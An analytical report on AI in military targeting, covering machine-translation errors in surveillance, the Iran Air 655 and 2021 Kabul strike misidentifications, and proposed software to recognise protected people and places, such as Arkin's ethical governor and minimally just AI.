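Soldiers are now also trying out ordinary phone apps. In September 2025, US Army medical staff spent a week with Angolan counterparts testing translation between English and Portuguese. *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps* (Simkins, 2025) describes an app that shows both languages side by side, so each person speaks, then waits for the other to read before continuing. The soldiers liked it, but the article gives only their impressions, and Portuguese is easier to translate than a dialect that few people write. Africa Command's chief science officer, quoted by NTSA, a US military training association, said that AI translation may not be focused on such languages.

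General-purpose chatbots can translate too. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more families of models joined Google's Gemini there in August. All three can translate a document that a user pastes in. Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, has trained its own language model on intercepted calls and texts to handle spoken Arabic, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

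Few public figures show how accurate these newer tools are on dialects or noisy speech, and there seem to be none for military use comparable to those from the MIT trial. For Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, human linguists tested language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. It reports that the models perform considerably worse in languages with little training data, but gives no error rate.

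Language models also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Older systems often produced obvious nonsense, which prompted the soldier to ask again. A language model usually writes a smooth sentence whether or not the translation is right. GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* describes translations whose meaning changes each time the software runs, from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons". OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech model, can insert text that nobody said, including violent language. A patient in a clinic may look puzzled at an invented sentence, but the same sentence in a transcript of an intercepted call looks like evidence.

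### The arrest over a greeting

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning on a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, where he worked. He added a greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

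A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest (Magid, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, 2017). The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but police would neither confirm nor deny its account (Inquirer Technology, *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017). Facebook apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*).

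Linguists who discussed the case in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) did not settle how the error arose. One commenter thought the short colloquial form the man had used might be missing from the formal texts that developers train systems on. Others pointed out that changing one letter gives a verb meaning "slaughter". Any of them could have caught the mistranslation in seconds by reading the man's post.

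The photograph seemed to confirm the translation because attackers had used bulldozers before, although it just showed a man at work. Police noticed their mistake only when they questioned him, and they released him within hours. Someone targeted in an air strike because of a mistranslation would have no chance to explain what they meant.

### Arabic to Hebrew in the Gaza war

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, is the fullest account of translation errors in targeting. It describes how the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and voice messages collected through mass surveillance. Analysts could then cross-check the results with the military's own target-recommendation software. Microsoft confirmed, in a statement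 reported by Fortune, that it provided the military with AI services, including language translation.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The longer version of the investigation, in The Durango Herald, gives his example. The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher is also the word for "payment". In one case the software used the wrong meaning and the person checking the translation missed it, which could have put people discussing payments on target lists. The officer said he happened to be there and caught the mistake.

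Even a small error rate would matter with a word like this, because people talk about payments far more often than about grenade launchers. Wrong flags could easily outnumber right ones, as they could when a system looks for the few rocket launchers among many ordinary vehicles.

The same officer described a spreadsheet called "finals" in Arabic, attached to the profiles of several people whom the system had marked as potential militants. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students from one part of Gaza. He said that it was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that without his intervention the military could have wrongly flagged those people. The reporters do not say that mistranslation caused this error. A person or program may instead have misjudged what the document was.

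Both stories come from one anonymous officer, who says he stopped the error in time in each case. They show that bad translations got past a first check, but not how often this happened or whether anyone died because of it.

The Israeli military declined to answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI. It said its AI tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped minimise civilian casualties. It also said that analysts independently examine targets with senior officers, and that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. It published no error rates to support the claim about accuracy.

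### Safeguards and how well they work

Human review is the main safeguard, and it would almost certainly have prevented the arrest at Beitar Illit. It is also reportedly common. SecurityBrief reports that only 1.8% of respondents to a survey by Lilt, a company that sells translation services, said they send out AI translations without review. But a reviewer may still miss an error, as in the case of the launcher grip, and the volume of material makes careful review difficult. A Guardian headline listed in OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) refers to "a million calls an hour". If software picked out one call in a thousand and a linguist needed five minutes for each, the military would need more than 80 linguists on duty at all hours.

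Reviewers also mostly see what the software has already marked as suspicious. If the software mistranslates the sentence that shows a man is a shopkeeper, and nobody reviews that call, the error stays in his file.

Keeping the original next to the translation lets a reviewer go back to what the person said. The AP reports that a profile in the Israeli system shows the time of a call and the names and numbers of the people on it, but an analyst has to take an extra step to hear the recording or see the translated transcript. An analyst in a hurry may skip that step, and the recording is little help to someone who doesn't know the dialect.

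Back-translation catches garbled sentences but not mistranslations of words with two meanings. If the software translates the Arabic word as "grip" and then translates "grip" back into Arabic, the original word reappears and the translation looks correct.

Software could also attach a confidence mark to each word, since speech recognisers and translation engines already calculate how likely each choice is. This would help with mumbled speech or rare words, but not when the software gives a wrong word a high probability. Running a language model several times on the same passage and comparing the results might expose some of those errors. If a word changes from "grain" to "weapons" between runs, a linguist needs to check it.

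There is little public evidence on how well any of these safeguards work in intelligence. The MIT trial used back-translation, but every soldier who relied on the machine had it, so the results don't show how much back-translation helped. No published trial appears to have measured how many mistranslations Arabic-speaking reviewers catch in intercepted calls. An army could measure this without much extra work by adding known errors to the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they notice.

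## Mistaken attacks made without AI: Iran Air Flight 655 and the 2021 Kabul strike

Any targeting software also has to do better than human judgment. People mistake civilians for enemies without AI, and investigators have traced two American cases in some detail. In 1988 a warship's crew had seven minutes to judge an approaching aircraft and mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an enemy plane. In 2021 a drone team in Kabul watched a civilian for eight hours and mistook him for an enemy.

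### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that the military also used. US warships were in the Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq war, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off.

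Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which connects its radar, displays and missiles. The tapes recorded the aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second, so the investigators could compare this data with what the crew remembered.

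They also had the signals from the plane's transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Civil aircraft answer in Mode III. Mode II is for military aircraft, which can also use Mode III.

| | On the tapes | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, which US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
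| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | Often about 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | Up to 445 knots |
| Flight path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, just over three miles from its centre | Turning towards an attack position |

The first error came from a separate device for querying transponders. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device stayed set to the airport's range until someone changed it by hand, and nobody did for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14. Several F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had received warnings of an attack over the July 4 weekend.

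About three minutes after take-off, someone labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed.

The second error concerned altitude. When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, the petty officer who passed on information about air contacts began calling out that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The large screen couldn't show altitude, and Rogers was concentrating on the speedboats. His air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking his own console.

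A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the inquiry that this could be "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Several people later recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which made the story more consistent, but that was roughly the altitude of the wreck as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

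The crew had sent repeated warnings, some on a military frequency, and also took the plane's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not listening to the civilian emergency channel. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known which aircraft the ship meant.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to shoot at 20 miles but waited, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar. The captain of another US warship, the Sides, some 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew recalled evaluating it as a civilian flight. Unlike Rogers's ship, the Sides was not fighting speedboats, and the plane was not heading straight for it.

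### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected its output. The paper uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice from a machine.

The inquiry doesn't support this account. Aegis gave the crew no correct identification to reject. It measured where the aircraft was and recorded its transponder code, but did not work out what kind of aircraft it was. The radar operators could not even tell its size. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People made the identifications in the system, first as "unknown, assumed enemy" and then as "F-14". The crew had in fact put too much trust in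 one electronic reading, the stray Mode II code.

A weaker version of the claim is better supported. The recorded data fitted an airliner, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. Crowe doubted that the errors were decisive, because an attacking pilot could also use a civilian code and fly inside an airway. That is a fair point about the transponder but less so about altitude, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

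The distinction affects the remedy. The crew lacked an easy way to see whether the plane was climbing, whereas a crew that overruled a correct identification would need training to trust the machine. Crowe recommended showing changes in altitude on the large screen, and Fogarty suggested studying a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Neither change requires AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

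Software that identified aircraft could probably have helped too. The crew had a timetable, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. A program could have allowed for a delay and combined the timetable with the aircraft's climb, airway and civilian code. It could also have warned that the spoken reports contradicted the radar.

Choosing the right data for such a program would have been harder. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 contacts by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. A model trained on those encounters would have learned that a challenged aircraft is almost never civilian, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Iranian military aircraft had also used civilian codes and airways, so a program that treated both as proof that an aircraft was civilian would have been easy to deceive.

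### Eight hours over Kabul

On August 29, 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, a drone strike killed ten civilians at a family home in Kabul. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians, lists seven children among the dead, the youngest aged two. The strike targeted Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike team based in Qatar followed his car through the city, wrongly believing he was a threat. The team thought the car contained explosives for an Islamic State attack.

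Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law or criminal negligence. The Intercept (2021) reported that these errors built up during eight hours of aerial surveillance. The Pentagon published only a one-page summary of Said's findings, so outsiders cannot follow the mistake minute by minute as they can for Flight 655.

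An earlier military investigation, since released, gives more detail. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how the team read ordinary actions as signs of a plot. Ahmadi loaded a package "gingerly" and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened and shut a gate behind his car.

Such observations should have changed the team's estimate very little, because innocent people do the same things. If every bomber and three in four ordinary drivers shut the gate, seeing a driver shut it raises the odds that he is a bomber by only a third. If the odds start at 1 to 100, three independent observations of this strength would raise them to about 1 to 42. Hours of video can produce many such observations, which will seem to make a strong case if nobody asks how often innocent people do the same things.

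According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said told reporters that he'd had weeks to examine material the strike team had to digest in hours. Time pressure was part of the problem, but the team had nearly 70 times as long as the crew of the Vincennes and spent much of that time collecting evidence for a belief it already held.

The team also failed to notice a child who was visible in video of the compound two minutes before the launch, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. This error was separate from mistaking Ahmadi for a bomber, because the missile would have killed the children around him even if he had been one.

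Lewis and Ilachinski think that AI might have spotted people entering the area and paused the strike. They think it might also have compared Ahmadi's stops with a map of civilian and humanitarian sites. He reportedly visited his aid organisation's office that day. The US military counted visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a person, but had no equivalent process for visits to places that suggested innocence.

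The alert about people is the more convincing of the two ideas for preventing the children's deaths, because the child was visible in the video before the launch. It's uncertain whether a detector would have caught the child in real time without raising so many false alarms that operators ignored it. Image recognition could have correctly identified a man, a car, a package and a gate without correcting the mistake about Ahmadi, because the team needed to know who he was and what he was carrying. A program that rated his behaviour as suspicious could even have strengthened the false belief if its developers had shared the team's assumptions.

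Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about drone operations in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that there are deeper problems in how the military identifies its targets. Records from other strikes support that argument.

### The same mistakes in the Pentagon files

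The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and received more than 1,300. The military had accepted just over 200 of the reports as "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

Hathaway and Khan describe two cases that closely resemble the Kabul strike. In one, an air strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015 killed four civilians. Analysts had taken the site for an Islamic State headquarters partly because men outside opened and closed a gate for cars. The analysts saw no weapons but reasoned that fighters would hide them, so no video of the men could have cleared them.

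In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory near Raqqa saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It bombed a truck that had left the compound, and the blast reflected off a nearby building and looked like a second explosion. The task force took this as confirmation and got approval to hit three more buildings. Military analysts later concluded that the compound was probably a cotton gin.

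Better image recognition could have helped in some other cases. In Ramadi in 2015, observers saw an "unknown heavy object" being dragged into a building, and reviewers later recognised it as a small person, probably a child. A detector trained on overhead images of children might have flagged the object as a possible child if the picture was sharp enough.

Strikes in Tabqa, Syria, killed ten civilians in March 2017. The case for calling one building an Islamic State headquarters rested on a single report almost six months old, and the military had only about a minute of video of the building from before and after the strike. A supposed weapons factory had previously been a bakery. No detector could have made up for the missing evidence, and a simple warning that the information was old would have been more useful than a better image classifier.

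Several sources can also agree and all be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the attack, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. The software's value would depend on its having information that the people did not already share. Aboard the Vincennes, three others backed the report of a descent, and the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that view independently.

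### How large a share of the harm is misidentification?

Estimates range from 4% to about half, partly because the studies cover different wars and count different things.

| Evidence | Counted | Misidentification | Failure to detect civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Ilachinski, Afghanistan | Incidents | About half | No separate figure |
| Pentagon files, Iraq and Syria | Incidents the military accepted as credible | 4% | About a fifth |
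| New York Times visits to strike sites | Incidents | 17% | 37% |
| New York Times visits to strike sites | Deaths and injuries | Nearly a third | Nearly three quarters |

The New York Times figures come from Khan's reporting, which Hathaway and Khan use. The figures describe factors in an incident, so one strike can count under both headings.

Lewis and Ilachinski used the military's records and, where available, outside reports, but they give no exact count behind "about half". Their figure covers ground troops as well as aircraft, and soldiers who feel threatened often have only seconds to decide. The Pentagon files concern the campaign against Islamic State, which held whole cities. The military planned many strikes on buildings in advance during that campaign.

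The type of enemy matters too. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) explains that US forces found it easier to identify Iraq's regular army in 2003, because its soldiers mostly wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas. Once an insurgency developed, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys became the main cause of civilian casualties, causing more than 500 in the first half of 2005.

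The 4% is probably too low. If the military still believes that a dead civilian was a fighter, it may record no civilian casualty, so misidentification is the kind of error its own files are most likely to miss. First accounts can also repeat the original mistake. Crowe initially announced that Flight 655 had been diving and outside its airway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The military's files acknowledge dead or injured children in 27% of the credible incidents, compared with 62% in the sample that reporters checked on the ground. That sample is limited to places that reporters could reach and where they could find witnesses.

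Differing definitions also explain some of the gap. Hathaway and Khan discuss the Tabqa strikes under the failure to detect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski's definition of misidentification could include an attack on a civilian place that the military believed was a valid target. The true share for Iraq and Syria may therefore be well above 4%, but the files can't show whether it approaches one half.

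### How much better identification could save

If software prevented half of all misidentifications and changed nothing else, the number of incidents that harm civilians would fall by about 25% using the Afghan estimate, 8.5% using the figure from the site visits, and 2% using the Pentagon files. These are upper limits because some incidents have a second cause, as the Kabul strike did, and would harm civilians anyway.

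Some misidentifications have cheaper remedies than AI. Lewis and Ilachinski describe checkpoints where soldiers warned drivers with green lasers, which some drivers took as a signal to go. Clear signs and rumble strips address that problem better than software that classifies vehicles. In Afghanistan, new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, among other changes, reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year.

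When the target is correct, a tool that finds the civilians around it is more useful. If a camera shows a child crossing a courtyard, software could alert the crew, though the alert may come too late if someone enters the area after the weapon is on its way. Secondary explosions can kill people beyond the area that planners checked, and better recognition of the target won't prevent that unless it also reveals what is stored inside. Lewis and Ilachinski also found cases where troops assumed that everyone had fled heavy fighting, but families were sheltering inside buildings, where a drone camera cannot see them.

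## Proposals for software that recognises protected people and places

Most targeting software searches for things to attack, but a few researchers have proposed software that looks for signs that a weapon should hold fire, such as a red cross on a roof or a soldier with raised hands. Their proposals differ in how much they leave to the machine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would let an armed robot check whether its own attacks were lawful. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, researchers in Australia, proposed a much simpler system that would stop a weapon from hitting protected people and places but leave every decision to attack to a person.

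### Arkin's ethical governor

Soldiers under fire are frightened, some want revenge for dead friends, and many shoot early because waiting could get them killed. Arkin argues that a robot feels neither fear nor anger and has no need to protect itself, so it could wait for better information even at the risk of being destroyed. It could also avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that the inquiry suspected aboard the Vincennes. Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) builds on the hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically in battle than people currently do, which Arkin presents as a thesis for research, not a description of existing robots.

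The argument is strongest for checkpoints and firefights, where soldiers fear for their lives. It is weaker for the 2021 Kabul strike, because the strike team was far from any danger.

The ethical governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out, and applies four tests.

1. **Identification.** The software estimates what the target is and how certain the estimate is. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire.
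2. **Prohibitions.** Some rules come from the law of war and others from the orders for the mission. A single broken prohibition blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one rule must require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. **Harm.** The software searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to civilians. It blocks the attack if even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance.

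Arkin's group tested this kind of software, called an ethical governor, on a simulated drone in 2009. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allowed attacks. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

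The program reached that result by rating targets from 1 to 5. It allowed no civilian harm for a target rated 1, and up to "high" harm for one rated 5. The developers made these values up for the demonstration, and someone would still have to choose the values for a real version.

The simulation also assumed that the drone had already identified the fighters, the hospital and the taxi correctly, which is the hardest part. It showed that a program can apply rules to correct facts, but the people who attacked Flight 655 and the car in Kabul had their facts wrong. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use Arkin's system. Arkin told Weng in an interview for the website Robohub that the group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

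### Software that can only withhold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, treat Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at "maximally just" AI, which reasons about everything the law permits or requires. They propose "minimally just" AI instead. A person picks the target through the normal military process, and the weapon carries a program with a short, fixed list of things not to hit, including protected symbols, the locations of places such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If the weapon's sensor unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, the weapon disregards the attack order and follows a preset failsafe. Such a program might stop a missile heading for a Red Cross building, or a guided bomb about to hit a railway bridge as a passenger train arrives.

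Galliott and Scholz think a minimally just weapon is easier to justify than a machine that selects targets, mainly because of what happens when the software is wrong. The latter can start an attack on civilians that no person would have ordered. A minimally just weapon can't, because a person has already chosen its target. If it fails to recognise a red cross, it hits that target, as it would have done without the software.

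Galliott and Scholz add that a short list of prohibitions needs much less interpretation than a judgment about proportionality, and that developers could implement it with existing technology. Commanders who left hard decisions to more complex software might also lose the skill to make them. They therefore see a moral duty to develop the minimal version, but consider the maximal one optional and possibly unethical.

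Their comparison gives little weight to false alarms. A missile that turns away because a tarpaulin resembles a red cross may leave an enemy gun firing at a town. After a few such cases, an army might make the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real crosses.

Adding the program to an existing weapon would require a new legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law, and this includes modified weapons. Galliott and Scholz suggest that these reviews could make recognising protected objects a recommended standard. They also want developers to share code and training images openly, so that poorer countries can afford the technology and outsiders can find its weaknesses. The ICRC wants states to also review decision-support software that affects how forces use weapons.

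### Warnings for the people who plan a strike

CNA analysts Lewis and Ilachinski would put the software on the screens of the people who plan and approve attacks. In 2022 they recommended four uses for it, based on patterns in real incidents.

One proposal is for software that gives an alert when someone enters the target area. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they may not see a passer-by until it is too late to divert the weapon. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding, and software could monitor that wider view throughout.

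Software could also compare the pictures used for the casualty estimate with newer ones. Extra cars outside a building, for example, may mean that more people are inside. Weeks may pass between the estimate and the strike, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process for checking whether anything had changed.

The other two uses are to warn that a drone is no longer following the vehicle it started with, and to recognise symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. Crews can miss a symbol because they are focused on a threat, or because an infrared camera makes colours hard to tell apart. Software that receives only the infrared image would have the same difficulty with colour.

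Detecting changes could also help with updating no-strike lists, although that is not one of the four. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a warehouse that has become a religious centre but is still listed as a warehouse in the targeting data. The lack of an up-to-date site check is also an issue in the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which Georgia Tech (2026) says may have involved a US intelligence failure.

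The US software firm Palantir sells a related tool that requires operators to check data on nearby schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Users choose the data sources, so the check covers only what those sources contain. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* points out that databases often leave out the informal routes by which people in a war zone reach aid and basic services.

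The magazine also presents such checks as a way to speed up target approval. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told it that planners in 2015 could need more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved because of strict limits on civilian harm. A tool that reassures commanders about civilians may therefore make strikes more frequent as well as more careful.

CNA's 2023 follow-up, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm, and every incident the analysts reviewed involved at least one. Four kinds of alert are unlikely to cover all 12. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski also saw no sign that armed forces were seeking tools to protect civilians.

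### Athena AI and a test with cadets

The best-documented attempt to build such a tool comes from Athena AI, a company in Brisbane. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project adopted the idea of minimally just AI in 2018. The software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object must not be attacked. It also displays its confidence and the probability of blast damage, and leaves the decision to the operator.

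A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a hard decision with little intelligence available. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers then worked out which rules the software should apply. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

This is a careful design process, but Roberson and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They are also not independent, since Bornstein works for Athena AI and another author, Scholz, works for the research centre that helped to design the system. The first benefit listed in a brochure from Athena AI (2023) is "faster and more effective sensor to effector cycles", meaning less time between spotting a target and firing at it. Compliance with the law comes later in the list.

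There is very little field evidence for any of these proposals. Lewis and Ilachinski say that Australian forces have run field experiments showing that recognising protected symbols is useful, but they give no figures. No public source appears to show how often such software has stopped a strike in a war, or how many protected sites it has missed.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a controlled test, which took place in 2024. Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. There were 54 cadets in the first round and 27 in the second, which used darker, blurrier video. Each cadet watched 12 clips of a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels imitating those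 of a system like Athena, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. In one set of clips, the object in the person's hands mattered far more. In the statistical model, cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when someone in military clothing held a rifle, but a 32% chance when the same person held an oddly shaped camera and the correct decision was not to shoot. Both estimates are for clear video with a wrong label, but correct labels did not significantly improve decisions.

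A better system might still have helped, since wrong labels were as common as correct ones across the clips and many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. They also had about 20 seconds and a fairly simple scene, so they could mostly rely on their own eyes. The labels named objects such as guns and phones, so the experiment did not test whether a warning about a hospital or a surrendering soldier would change anyone's mind.

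### Faked signs and unmarked civilians

An enemy who knows that a weapon turns away from red crosses can paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that armies could expose false signs by checking them with the Red Cross. Their weapon would also stop only for signs that the planners did not expect, so staff who know that a depot carries a false cross can account for it before launch. The same exception would let a strike go ahead if staff wrongly believed that a real hospital was a fake.

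Lewis and Ilachinski would have the software alert a person rather than make the decision itself, because even a genuine hospital can lose its protection. *A next-generation protective emblem*, a 2024 proposal, considers machine-readable emblems that use encryption and authentication to prevent copying and other misuse. A hospital would need the equipment, though, and might not want to broadcast its position to an army it distrusts.

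An enemy might also try to fool the image recognition. In one experiment, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and a classifier identified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team found that standard detectors still recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team, because the first had cropped the signs out of the pictures by hand, which a weapon could not do. These results date from 2017 and 2018 and concern road signs, so they are weak evidence of how well a current detector would find a deliberately altered red cross.

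Most civilians carry no protective sign. Neither Flight 655 nor the car in Kabul had one that a camera could have recognised. The usual response is to add other cues. CNA's alert would react to any person entering the area, and a list of coordinates can include an unmarked school.

Athena AI also tries to recognise non-combatants, which gives up some of the simplicity that made minimally just AI easy to defend. Software can recognise a red cross by its shape, but whether a man in ordinary clothes is a non-combatant depends on what he is doing and why. Software that covers more civilians has to make more of the judgments that Galliott and Scholz wanted to leave to people.

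### When no warning appears

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "omission errors", in which an automated system gives no warning and the person therefore fails to act. Software that warns only about protected sites can cause this error if operators take the absence of a warning as permission to fire. In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of their own proposal.

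Suppose that over a year, planners propose attacks on 100 protected sites, and careful staff catch 90 of them. The army then adds a checker that catches 80% of protected sites, whether or not the staff have noticed them.

| | Caught by staff | Missed by staff | Also missed by the checker, so attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90 | 10 | 10 (no checker) |
| Checker, staff as careful as before | 90 | 10 | 2 |
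| Checker, staff catch only half | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Checker, staff stop checking | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The share of protected sites that the army attacks is the share that staff miss multiplied by the share that the software misses. With careful staff, this is 10% × 20% = 2%. If staff miss half, it is 50% × 20% = 10%, the same as with careful staff and no software. If staff stop checking altogether, it is 20%, twice the share without the software.

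A supporter could fairly reply that staff are unlikely to become five times as careless, but the calculation also assumes that the checker is just as good at finding the sites that staff miss. Some sites may be hard for both, such as a clinic that has no emblem and appears in no database. Suppose the checker still catches 80 of the 100 sites, but only two of the ten that careful staff miss. The army then attacks eight protected sites even if nobody relaxes. If staff catch 75 sites instead of 90, and the 15 extra misses are all easier sites, the checker misses two of those. The total returns to ten, the same as with careful staff and no checker, so a modest loss of attention is enough to cancel the benefit in this case.

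Roberson and colleagues want operators trained to know when to trust the software and when to cross-check it. It could also help if the display read "no emblem found in this image" instead of showing a green light. Galliott and Scholz's version avoids part of the problem because the program runs inside the weapon, so the crew need not see a reassuring screen before launch. But they would still know the weapon had the program, and might check less because of it.

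The cadets distrusted the labels, which shows that people do not always defer to software, but they had just watched it make many mistakes. Staff who have used a checker for months without noticing an error will probably trust it more.

### Recognising surrender

Raised arms and abandoned weapons are visible signs of surrender, but its legal meaning depends on more than a gesture. Human Flag summarises Article 41 of Additional Protocol I as protecting people who clearly express an intention to surrender or are incapacitated, provided they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. A soldier may raise his arms to give up or to signal to a comrade. One man in a trench may surrender while the man beside him keeps shooting. Someone lying still may be badly wounded or taking aim.

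In doubtful cases, the software could simply make the operator look again. A delay of a few seconds may mean only a missed chance to strike for a drone crew far from the fighting, but it could be fatal for a soldier facing an armed man at ten metres. Galliott and Scholz also include surrender beacons among the signals that a weapon should recognise. The software would then not have to interpret gestures, but soldiers would need to have a beacon, and the 2020 chapter lists denying combatants this technology as another possible consequence.

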